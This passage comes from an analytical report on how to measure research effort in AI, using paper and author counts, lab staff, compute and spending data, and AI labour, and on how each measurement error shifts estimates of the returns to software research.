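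### What the computer vision count implies

Computer vision shows how a tag can affect the estimate. Efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so g_A is ln 2 / 0.75, or 0.92 a year. The growth-ratio estimate was 1.45, so effort must have grown at 0.92/1.45, or 0.64 a year. The number of tagged authors therefore multiplied by about 1.9 each year, or nearly 600-fold over the decade.

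Much of the 600-fold increase presumably came from researchers who changed methods, since the number of people working on image recognition surely did not grow that much. Someone who had worked on image recognition for twenty years and took up neural networks in 2015 is counted as a new researcher that year. This is why narrow counts grow faster than broad ones when a field is young. If 1,000 people move into a specialty of 100 from elsewhere in the same broad field, the specialty grows elevenfold while the broad field stays the same size.

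If the estimator had counted a broader group, whose numbers grew by 10% a year, g_I would be ln 1.1, or 0.095. Then r would be 0.92/0.095, or about 9.7, even though the software, the years and the rate of progress are the same.

There is a reasonable case for counting only specialists, because the efficiency figure describes neural networks that classify photographs, and a researcher still designing image filters by hand in 2012 did little to reduce the compute those networks needed. But the specialists also drew on datasets, test procedures and ideas from the wider field, and on research from other fields. Ignoring outsiders and counting them fully both seem wrong, and r varies widely between those extremes. In an invented example, 100 specialists become 58,000 over ten years, inside a broader field that grows from 50,000 to 130,000. If outsiders count for nothing, r is 1.45. If each outsider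 contributes 1% as much as a specialist, r is 2.0, and at 10% it is 3.6. Even a small weight matters because outsiders outnumber specialists by about 500 to 1 at the start, so including them raises the starting level of effort.

Erdil and colleagues describe the same choice in computer chess, where one could count the people who build the leading engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing programs. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues gave up on one promising case because they didn't know how to count all the relevant research. They had a long series for the falling price of light, but the research behind it included electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

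In principle, the data could show which measure of effort is right, since the right one should help explain when progress speeds up and slows down. As a minimum test, Erdil and colleagues require that adding the effort series fit the record better than assuming effort has no influence (λ = 0). The usual count of American researchers fails this test for economy-wide productivity (p = 0.13). For the chess engine Stockfish, the number of tests its developers ran each day passes (p = 0.004). This test cannot be used on the tag counts because each field has only one average rate of progress.

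### How much a drifting count matters

Even within a chosen field, the number of authors can grow faster or slower than the research effort it stands for. The resulting error depends on how fast this count grew. The table uses Erdil and colleagues' growth ratios to show the effect if true effort grew by 0.05 a year less, or more, than the number of authors.

| Field | Implied growth of author count | r as estimated | r if effort grew 0.05 slower | r if effort grew 0.05 faster |
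|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.86 | 1.50 |
| SAT solvers | 0.08 | 4.17 | 10.5 | 2.60 |
| Linear programming | 0.07 | 1.51 | 4.83 | 0.89 |

A drift of this size matters little compared with the choice of tag in the fast-growing AI fields, but it can overwhelm the estimate in the older fields. A broad count of AI researchers would have the same weakness, because it would also grow slowly.

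### Papers per researcher

Paper counts and author counts are linked by simple arithmetic. The number of papers equals the number of authors, times the papers each author appears on, divided by the authors on each paper. In growth rates:

growth of papers = growth of authors + growth of papers per author − growth of authors per paper

Longer author lists therefore affect the two measures differently. If papers have more authors because each paper takes more work, a paper count misses some of the growth in effort, which makes the estimate of r too high. An author count includes the extra authors, but if they contributed little and would once have been thanked in a footnote instead, the count grows faster than effort and the estimate of r is too low.

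The two computer vision estimates give a rough idea of the size of the gap. Suppose Ho and Whitfill counted papers, and both estimates used the same rate of software progress. Their r of 1.26 then implies that papers grew at about 0.73 a year, against 0.64 for authors. Papers per author, net of any change in the length of author lists, would have risen by about 9% a year, or roughly 2.5-fold in a decade, which seems too much. Differences in the years covered, or revisions to the catalogue between the two studies, could explain part of it.

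AI writing tools are a newer reason for papers per author to rise. When a tool shortens the time needed to write up a result, the same research yields more papers, which makes the estimate of r too low if research effort is measured in papers. Author counts are less affected, although some people who would not have published before may now do so. The four estimates by Erdil and colleagues are unaffected because their efficiency data end in 2022 or earlier, before these tools were widely used.

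Writing tools that raise the number of papers per author can distort later estimates more, especially those covering short periods. With software progress of 1.10 a year, Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models corresponds to paper growth of about 0.58 a year. If writing tools raised papers per author by half between 2022 and 2025, they would add 0.135 a year to growth in the paper count over those three years. Measured growth of 0.58 would then mean that true effort grew at about 0.45, and r should be 2.46. Over a window from 2012 to 2025, the same increase would add only 0.03 a year, and the corrected r would be 2.00.

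Removing all the extra papers would be a mistake, though, because AI systems now do some of the research as well as the writing. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. They also cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. This work is research effort, but a count of human authors leaves it out, so from about 2025 onwards author counts probably grow too slowly and make r too high. Paper counts now have an error in each direction, and it is hard to say which is larger.

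### Research that labs do not publish

Both measures cover only published research. Ho and Whitfill raise this objection to their own method, noting that many people in AI research spend their time training models, which a count of papers doesn't directly represent. If companies do a growing share of the research, or publish less of their share over time, effort grows faster than the count and the estimate of r is too high.

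The shift of research towards companies is well supported. Ho and Whitfill report that the academic share of notable machine learning models has fallen, and that AI companies have been almost doubling their staff each year. There is less evidence on how much research companies leave unpublished, but we can still ask how much secrecy would change the conclusion.

Paper growth of 0.58 a year gives an r of 1.89 for language models. If all relevant research was published at the start of a five-year period but only half was at the end, effort grew ln 2 / 5, or 0.14 a year, faster than the number of papers, and r is 1.53. If only a quarter was published at the end, r is 1.28. The published share would have to fall to about 7% to bring r down to 1. Secrecy could therefore account for a good part of the gap between 1.89 and the threshold of 1, but it would have to be extreme to account for all of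 it. This calculation treats each paper as a fixed amount of effort. If the compute behind a typical paper also rose, r would be lower in every case.

### Changes in the catalogue

Changes in how a catalogue labels or covers papers can look like changes in research effort. If a paper is tagged "deep learning" because its abstract mentions the method, the count rises as the method becomes more fashionable to mention. The count also grows too fast if the catalogue covers recent years better than older ones, or if it includes preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from later years but misses their equivalents from earlier ones. All three errors make effort appear to grow faster than it did, which makes the estimate of r too low. Listing a preprint and its conference version as two works affects only paper counts, since the authors are the same people.

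Other faults instead make measured effort grow too slowly, which makes r too high. A catalogue takes time to add new papers, so the final year may be incomplete. The reinforcement learning series has efficiency data for only 2015 to 2019. If a fifth of the authors were missing from its last year, the true growth of effort would be 0.51 a year instead of 0.46, and r would fall from 1.66 to 1.48. The same gap at the end of a ten-year series would have less than half the effect. Unique-author counts also grow too slowly if the catalogue merges people who share a name and does so more often as the field gets larger.

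Small changes of this kind could easily add up to the 0.05 a year used in the table. An error of that size is tolerable for computer vision, but for SAT solvers it means r could be anywhere from about 2.6 to more than 10, before allowing for other sources of error.

### Counting people in computing occupations

Government statistics on occupations avoid some of these problems, since they include people who never publish. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measured research labour by the number of people in the United States employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. They acknowledge that this group is much wider than AI, but argue that this does no harm if the number of AI researchers stays in constant proportion to it.

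The assumption that a constant share of computer scientists work on AI probably fails for the recent past. Douglas and Verstyuk make the same assumption about computing hardware, but then give evidence against it. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's share of hardware rose that much, its share of computer scientists is very unlikely to have stayed constant.

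An occupation count that misses this shift makes r too high, possibly by a lot. If the occupation grew by 5% a year, for example, dividing the 0.92 for computer vision by that growth would give an r of about 19. If the share of the occupation working on AI also doubled over the decade, effort would have grown by a further 0.07 a year, and r would fall to about 8. Both values are far above the 1.45 from tagged authors, because the calculation still includes the broad base.

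Douglas and Verstyuk also treat papers as an output of research, while the tag-based estimates use them as a stand-in for effort. They find that the number of papers on artificial intelligence has doubled about every ten years over the long run. By comparison, the number of tagged authors in computer vision doubled about every 13 months. If papers are an output, each publishable result may take more work than the last. In a field where that happens, the number of papers will grow more slowly than effort, and an r based on papers will be too high.

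Their results give this some support. They predict output from computing hardware and labour, and find that the number of papers mostly exceeded the prediction in earlier decades and has usually fallen short of it in the last one. Scores on machine learning benchmarks mostly did the opposite. Assuming faster growth in AI computing since 2010 improves the fit for the other measures but not for papers. This pattern could arise if companies were doing more of the research and publishing less of it, or if papers were getting harder to write. It is hard to reconcile with a large rise in papers per unit of effort, at least before AI writing tools arrived. But the labour series is so broad that this evidence is only suggestive.

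### Newcomers and established researchers

Every headcount gives a student with one workshop paper the same weight as the head of a large research group. At the growth rate implied for computer vision, at least 47% of the authors in any year were not in the count the year before. This does not necessarily mean that the count overstates effort, even if newcomers know less.

As long as growth is steady, effective effort stays a fixed fraction of the researcher count, and the estimate of r is correct. But when a field suddenly starts growing faster, the share of newcomers rises, the count grows faster than effective effort, and the estimate of r is too low.

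A gradual decline in the quality of recruits would also affect the estimates. Erdil and colleagues cite work by economists suggesting that the next researcher a field attracts may be less productive than the average one already there. If the average author's contribution fell by 3% a year, the computer vision estimate would rise from 1.45 to 1.52. Douglas and Verstyuk have some evidence against a large decline. Since 1970, real wages in the occupations they count have kept a constant premium over general wages, which is hard to explain if the typical worker was becoming steadily less able. However, wages across all of computing may be a poor guide to ability in a specialty that grew 600-fold.

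Whether to correct for such a decline depends on the purpose of the estimate. A forecast about hiring more people should count it as part of diminishing returns, because it is a real effect of expansion. But copies of an AI researcher would be equally able however many there were, so a forecast about AI researchers should remove the decline, which gives a higher r.

### Checks to run before trusting a count

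The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with several definitions of the field. For computer vision, an estimator could count papers tagged both "computer vision" and "deep learning", papers tagged "computer vision" alone and papers tagged "deep learning" alone, and report all three values of r. It is best to choose the definitions before calculating anything, because the values vary enough to support almost any conclusion. Counting papers from the same past year in an old and a new release of the catalogue would show how much of the apparent growth comes from revisions.

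Counting both papers and authors takes almost no extra work, and the same data include the average length of author lists. If papers and authors grow at the same rate, a rise in papers per author is unlikely to be a serious problem, unless longer author lists are hiding it. If papers grow faster than authors after 2022, the likely causes are writing tools or research done by AI, and the estimate should perhaps stop before then.

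Someone has to read the tagged papers to find out whether they are the right ones, because comparing counts cannot show this. A reader could draw 200 tagged papers at random from the first year and 200 from the last, and judge whether each one could plausibly have helped improve the software in question. Suppose 60% pass in the first year and 30% in the last, a decade later. Relevant papers then grew more slowly than tagged ones, by ln 2 / 10, or about 0.07 a year. If the paper count had grown at 0.64 a year, the corrected growth rate would be 0.57, and r would rise from 1.45 to about 1.63. The 95% sampling error on r with these samples is about 0.07 either way, far less than the uncertainty that this check removes.

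The tags can also miss relevant papers. A reader can check for this by listing the methods that developers use in current models, finding the papers that introduced them, and seeing how many carry the chosen tags. For example, a language-model count would miss the paper that introduced residual connections, a standard part of language models, because it came out of computer vision research. If the share of these papers that carry the tags falls over time, effort grew faster than the count and the estimate of r is too high.

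## Measuring research effort from staff and compute inside AI labs

Paper counts miss research that a lab doesn't publish. Tracking the number of researchers at one lab and the compute they use over time avoids this problem, but ignores academic research and other outside help. Labs publish few of these numbers, so most of the work is estimating how much of the company-wide totals goes to research. The table shows this calculation for an invented lab, with compute in arbitrary units.

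| Series | First year | Three years later | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 300 | 8,100 | 1.10 |
| Researchers | 210 | 2,835 | 0.87 |
| Researchers, weighted by seniority | 420 | 4,253 | 0.77 |
| All compute | 100 | 2,700 | 1.10 |
| Compute for serving customers | 20 | 1,350 | 1.40 |
| Compute for final training runs | 20 | 270 | 0.87 |
| Compute for experiments | 59 | 945 | 0.92 |
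| Compute for AI systems doing research work | 1 | 135 | 1.64 |

If software efficiency triples every year, measuring research effort by the company's total staff or total compute gives an r of 1.00. Counting only researchers gives 1.27, and counting only compute for experiments gives 1.19. The totals grew faster than these research inputs because the lab was turning into a business, with more salespeople and many more customers to serve.

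### From headcount to researchers

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier labs grew 2 to 3 times a year between 2023 and 2025, a log growth rate of 0.69 to 1.10 per year. If staff were the only input and efficiency tripled each year, r would be between 1.00 and 1.59. Epoch AI's public collection of staff and compute figures by company is the easiest place to start a time series.

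Such a headcount covers the whole company. The number of researchers is the headcount times the share of staff who do research, so its growth rate is the headcount's growth rate plus the share's. In the invented lab, the research share fell from 70% to 35% over three years, so the number of researchers grew more slowly than the headcount by ln 2 / 3, or 0.23 a year. Using the headcount therefore overstates the growth in research effort and makes r too low. The same error will occur for a real lab that has added sales, legal and support staff faster than researchers, but no frontier lab publishes its research share year by year, so the size of the error is a guess.

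Counting only people whose job title is "researcher" can make the estimate of r too high. Engineers who build training systems also find improvements, and if they do a growing share of a lab's research, the count grows more slowly than the lab's actual research effort.

Seniority matters for the same reason. In the invented lab, the share of researchers who were senior fell from half at the start to a quarter at the end. In the weighted row, each senior researcher counts as three junior ones, so effort grew at 0.77 a year instead of 0.87, which raises r from 1.27 to 1.42. Relative pay is a natural source for the weights, as long as they stay fixed. Measuring effort by actual payroll would count a pay rise as extra research, which makes r too low when labs bid against each other for the same people.

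Staff series often combine several sources, which can distort growth estimates. If a series switches from press reports to a commercial database that counts twice as many people, the switch adds 0.23 a year to measured growth over a three-year window. It is better to use one source throughout, even a poor one.

### What labs use their compute for

Measures of research effort should exclude the compute used to serve customers, because serving them does not improve software. Including it makes the estimate of r too low when that compute is growing faster than the compute used for research. Final training runs mostly apply what researchers have already found, although labs do learn something from them. Experiments include small test runs, failed runs and whole models that the lab never releases. AI systems that write code or run experiments for researchers also use compute, but they are better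 counted as labour.

Epoch AI used press reports about documents shown to investors to estimate how OpenAI split its compute spending in 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research, and said the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, in which case OpenAI would have spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development compute.

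It then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million. The estimate for all the final runs was about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the share would be about 8%. The documents dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

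Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The accounts gave research compute spending directly. For the final runs, Denain and Wu estimated how many arithmetic operations it took to train each released model and converted these into dollars. For example, a run of 10^24 operations on chips that can do 10^15 a second, but achieve a quarter of that in practice, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $2.2 million.

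Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Both percentages are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run cost comes from one video model, whose estimated cost has a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true percentage is probably lower.

The best measurements come from a much smaller developer, the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) draws on usage records for the institute's Olmo 3 family of open models. Development used 6.85 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours, or 82.2%, and final runs used the rest. Development's share was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, and above 91% in every stage of post-training.

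In all of these estimates, experiments and other development work use far more compute than final runs, even though the methods and company sizes differ. For r, however, the trend in development's share of compute matters more than its level, and each estimate covers a single period. The only hint of a trend comes from an earlier study led by Morrison, which put development at about 50% of compute. Development compute would then have risen from equal to final-run compute to 4.6 times as much. Much of that increase comes from broader coverage, because the earlier study dealt mainly with pretraining. For pretraining alone, the ratio rose from about 1 to 2.2.

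Many researchers know only the training compute of released models, so they use its growth as a proxy for growth in experiment compute. If the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute rose from 1 to 2.2 over three years, this proxy would understate growth in experiment compute by 0.26 log points a year and make the estimate of r, the returns to research, too high.

Research compute can also be measured in different units, such as chip-hours, dollars or useful operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, since researchers wait between runs and debug failed jobs. Even in the final reinforcement learning runs for Olmo 3, the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to generate text. If labs learn to keep their chips busier, useful operations grow faster than chip-hours or dollars,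 so an r based on either of those is too high.

### Counting chips instead of dollars

Some labs disclose physical capacity. Epoch AI converted the total electric power of OpenAI's data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. A series built this way needs no price data, but it covers all of a lab's compute, so research use still has to be separated from other uses.

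When lab figures are missing, researchers sometimes use the world's supply of AI chips instead. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of threefold yearly growth in experimental compute partly on an estimate that the world total grew 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. If experimental compute were the only input, using 2.5-fold instead of threefold growth would raise r from 1.00 to 1.20.

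Growth in the world's compute supply is a poor guide to growth in a single lab's compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. When a lab is increasing its share of the world's chips, its compute grows faster than the world's, so using the world figure overestimates r for that lab.

### Deflating research spending

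An estimator who knows a lab's total research spending can skip the separate counts. Spending is price times quantity, summed over the inputs, so its growth splits into a price part and a quantity part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore write

growth in effort = growth in spending − growth in input prices

where the price index weights each input by its share of spending. They warn that no existing index fits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't.

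In an invented example, a lab has 100 researchers at $400,000 each and 60 units of compute at $1 million each, for a total of $100 million. A year later it has 150 researchers at $440,000 and 180 units of compute at $700,000, for a total of $192 million. The log of spending grew by ln 1.92, or 0.65. The table shows the results under different price indices, assuming efficiency triples in the same year.

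| Price index | Growth in prices | Growth in effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own mix of wages and compute | −0.19 | 0.84 | 1.31 |
| None | 0 | 0.65 | 1.68 |
| Consumer prices, up 3% | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.76 |
| Wages only | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.97 |
| Compute only | −0.36 | 1.01 | 1.09 |

The first row is right because it matches the actual growth in researchers and compute. Ordinary inflation is the easiest index to find, but it is one of the worst because it leaves out the fall in compute prices, which makes r much too high. Using compute prices alone makes r too low because it implies that researchers also keep getting cheaper to hire.

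The price of compute depends on what the compute is used for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If a lab spends the same amount on agents two years running, an index based on raw computing would understate the increase in the agent work that the money buys, which makes r too high. Experiments may need a different index, whichever best matches the calculations researchers actually run.

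### What company accounts contain

Denain and Wu could use the Chinese filings because the filings separate research compute from other costs. Epoch AI used the same filings for a fuller breakdown and used press reports to add Anthropic. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
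| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Audited accounts still leave room for interpretation. The $142 million for MiniMax covers nine months, while Denain and Wu's $141 million covers the twelve months ending on the same date. The two figures must measure different things unless MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in late 2024. A series that took one year from each source would be badly wrong, and whether it overstated or understated growth would depend on which source came first.

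Whether a company rents or buys chips can also distort the series. Rent appears as a yearly cost, while the price of purchased chips is usually spread over several years or, as with Z.ai, may be missing from the research figure. If a lab moves from renting to owning, a series based on rental payments understates the growth in its compute, and the estimate of r is too high.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to begin listing its shares, and had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by November 17. EconoTimes's *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes that figure from the filing and applies it to the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared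 with $433 million in all of 2023, and says it is growing about fourfold a year.

That growth rate covers all compute, but r should be calculated from research compute alone. The press figures for 2025 imply that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. If that share then fell to 40% in a year when total compute spending quadrupled, research compute spending would have grown 2.7-fold. If efficiency tripled in the same year, r would be 0.79 based on total spending and 1.12 based on research spending, before any correction for prices. Uncertainty about the research share is therefore enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

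Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the previous six months, but some of the increase could be due to higher prices for capacity it needed quickly. Treating a price rise as extra compute makes the estimate of r too low. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, but these don't belong in the series until Anthropic has the chips running.

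Accounting for staff is even harder, because labs pay researchers partly in shares. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter was −3%, or 15% after an adjustment that excludes share-based pay and some charitable contributions. On revenue of $16.956 billion, the gap is about $3.1 billion. About $2 billion of that was for matching donations, and most of the rest is presumably share-based pay. An estimate based on adjusted costs omits share-based pay, so if that pay has grown faster than salaries, r will be too high. Including it can make r too low, because the cost of new share awards can rise with the company's valuation even if the amount of research doesn't.

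None of these reported figures gives the number of Anthropic's researchers or the compute used for experiments. The press reports for 2025 do look fairly reliable where they can be checked against the filing. They put revenue at $4.5 billion, and the filing reported $4.585 billion.

### AI systems as research labour

Older series count human researchers and treat all research compute as compute for experiments. This was reasonable when AI did little of the research. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026), its launch announcement for that family of models, that the share of its research compute used to run models that write and test code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

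The announcement didn't give the share itself, but a 100-fold rise means it was at most 1% at the start. It could have gone from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter yet, or from 0.1% to 10%, which would make AI a substantial part of the research budget. Internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold over the same period. Both figures can be right if newer models use more compute per token, or if the token count includes departments such as sales that already used agents heavily. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

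Leaving out an input that grows this fast makes r too high. Suppose the other inputs triple each year, a log growth rate of 1.10, and coding inference averages 5% of research spending over the six months. A 100-fold rise in half a year is a log growth rate of 9.2 a year. Weighted by spending, total effort grows at 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 9.2, or about 1.51 a year. Including coding inference therefore lowers r from 1.00 to 0.73. If coding inference averaged 0.5% of spending instead, r would be 0.96.

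The figure of 0.73 would be too low because growth is far from balanced when effort rises this suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their calibration because its share of spending was probably still small, and their efficiency figure dates from 2024 anyway. Ending both series before coding agents became common seems the best option for now, although it excludes the most relevant period.

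A second omission is the quality of the AI labour. The same chips do more research when they run a better model. Cunningham and colleagues treat the effective number of AI researchers as K·C^γ, where K is the compute that runs them, C is capability and γ is the value of capability relative to numbers. They put γ at 0.15 to 0.3 when C is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. One more point on the index is then equivalent to 16% to 35% more compute. The 16 points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would multiply AI labour by between 11 and 120, with no extra chips.

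That range is too wide to use, and it rests on a 2023 study of older models. But it suggests that counting only compute could greatly understate the growth of AI labour, which would again make the estimate of r too high.

Productivity surveys are another way to measure AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Someone estimating r can multiply the number of human researchers by such a figure or add AI labour as a separate input. Doing both counts AI's contribution twice and makes the estimate of r too low.

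### Spending on data and training environments

Labs also pay for training data and practice environments. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of this spending and suggest inferring it from the revenue of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. When a supplier wins new customers, its revenue grows faster than any one customer's spending, so using unadjusted revenue makes the estimate of r too low for a single lab. Labs may also switch from buying data to generating it with their own models. Supplier revenue leaves out that data, which makes the estimate of r too high.

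Generating synthetic data for Olmo 3 took 4.9 million chip-hours, which Morrison and colleagues left out of the 8.34 million because the work ran on a different, less powerful kind of chip. It accounted for about a sixth of the project's carbon emissions from electricity use. Epoch AI's $5 billion figure for OpenAI, by contrast, already includes synthetic data, so adding a separate estimate would count the same compute twice.

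Building an environment and running it should be counted separately. Building one is research effort, since the lab can use it again for later models. Running one uses compute while a model practises, and the amount can be large. For the bigger Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating practice attempts took 87% of the energy in the post-training stages specific to that model. This compute counts as part of the final run if it is used there, and as an experiment if researchers are comparing environments. If outside contractors build the environment, the cost may appear under neither staff nor compute. MiniMax's "other" costs were larger than its staff costs, though the breakdown doesn't show how much went to data.

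The effect of leaving out data spending depends on the size of the data budget as well as its growth. Suppose spending on data and environments grows fivefold each year while spending on staff and compute triples, and prices stay the same. If data is a tenth of research spending, including it lowers r from 1.00 to 0.96. If it is three tenths, r falls to 0.88.

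## Combining compute and researchers into one measure of effort

A lab's researchers and its experimental compute usually grow at different rates, so an estimate of r needs a weight for each. The right weight is the input's elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1% and the other stays fixed. Company accounts don't contain elasticities, but under some assumptions an input's elasticity equals its cost share, the fraction of research spending that goes to it.

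### Why cost shares can serve as weights

The invented lab in the price-index example spent $60 million on compute and $40 million on researchers in its first year. If an extra dollar of compute had added more research effort than an extra dollar of salary, the lab could have moved a dollar from salaries to compute and got more effort for the same money. A lab that has found the cheapest mix can't gain from such a move, so an extra dollar must add the same amount of effort whichever input it buys.

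Raising compute by 1% would cost this lab $600,000, and raising staff by 1% would cost $400,000. Since a dollar adds the same effort whether the lab spends it on compute or staff, the extra compute adds 1.5 times as much effort as the extra staff. So the elasticities of effort with respect to compute and staff are in the same ratio as the lab's spending on each.

We can get the elasticities themselves if we assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles effort. Raising both inputs by 1% then raises effort by 1%, so the elasticities add up to 1 and must be 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the cost shares. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't restrict the model. Effort has no natural unit, so if doubling both inputs less than doubles the pace of progress, λ accounts for the difference.

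In symbols, let K be experimental compute at price p, and L be researchers at wage w. Minimising the cost of a given effort I requires

p = μ ∂I/∂K and w = μ ∂I/∂L

with the same μ in both. Multiplying the first equation by K and the second by L, and dividing by their sum, gives

pK / (pK + wL) = (K ∂I/∂K) / (K ∂I/∂K + L ∂I/∂L)

With constant returns, the denominator on the right equals I, by a result known as Euler's theorem. The right-hand side is then the elasticity of effort with respect to compute, and the left-hand side is compute's cost share, s. Growth in effort is therefore

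g_I = s g_K + (1 − s) g_L

In the invented lab, compute tripled in a year and staff grew by half. Compute's share averaged 0.63 over the two years, so the natural log of effort rose by 0.63 × 1.10 + 0.37 × 0.41, or 0.84. Deflating the lab's total spending gave the same figure.

### The estimate for OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill applied this formula to OpenAI for the years after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They took growth rates of 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 a year for staff from the company's compute spending and staff counts. They put compute's share at 0.67 and growth in software efficiency at 1.1 a year. These values imply that effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96.

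The compute share of 0.67 is the midpoint of two estimates by Ho and Whitfill. The first uses OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. The second, fuller estimate counts only research staff, includes their equity and uses a broader definition of research and development, which puts compute at about 75%.

Compute's share is similar at other companies. According to spending figures Epoch AI collected for 2025, compute made up 75% of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax, and 72% at Z.ai. At Anthropic it was at least 59%, since the published staff figure includes other costs. All three percentages count every employee, not just researchers, so they understate compute's share of research spending.

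Compute's exact share hardly affects r, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. With a share of 0.59, r is 0.99, and with 0.75 it is 0.93. Even at the extremes, r is 0.85 if only compute matters and 1.29 if only staff matter. But the estimate is close to the threshold of 1, and r exceeds it if compute's share is below about 0.56.

Errors in the growth rates matter more. Ho and Whitfill's figure for compute is growth in spending, and they don't correct it for falling prices. If the price of compute fell by 20% a year, the quantity grew at about 1.52, and r is 0.85. On the other hand, the spending includes compute for serving customers, which makes r too low. A newer estimate by Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. With that rate and the other inputs unchanged, r is 1.08.

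The September 2026 calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives an r of exactly 1. This result doesn't depend on the shares, because they assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year. They assume faster growth in staff and slower growth in compute than Ho and Whitfill do, and the two differences nearly cancel. The estimates of 0.96 and 1 are close, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both assume that software progress is about threefold a year. If software progress were tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the OpenAI figures would give an r of about 2.

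Neither calculation includes AI labour, whose share of spending was unknown. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic has since reported that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. If all of that compute ran AI systems doing research work, and compute was two thirds of research spending, AI labour's cost share was about 8%.

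That share also gives a rough measure of the feedback loop. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort responds to AI capability in proportion to AI labour's cost share times γ, the value of capability relative to numbers. With their γ of 0.15 to 0.3, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by 1.2% to 2.4%, far below the 15% required for a self-sustaining loop. The response should grow as labs spend more of their budgets on AI labour.

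### If compute stays fixed while AI labour grows

If AI systems replace the researchers but the lab gets no more chips, only the labour part of effort grows with software efficiency, and r = 1 is no longer the threshold. The new threshold depends on how well extra labour can substitute for compute.

Economists often start with the Cobb-Douglas form, in which each elasticity stays constant however much the inputs change:

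I = K^s L^(1−s)

If compute K is fixed and AI labour is proportional to efficiency A, a 1% rise in A raises effort by (1 − s)%. Progress accelerates only if (1 − s) × r is above 1. For OpenAI, this product is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32.

| Compute share | Growth in effort | r | (1 − share) × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

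The share has little effect on r but a large effect on the last column. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes a month. If experimental compute somehow grew along with AI labour, each later doubling would take about 3% longer than the one before. If compute stayed fixed, each would take 64% longer than the one before, so the next four would take 1.6, 2.7, 4.4 and 7.3 months.

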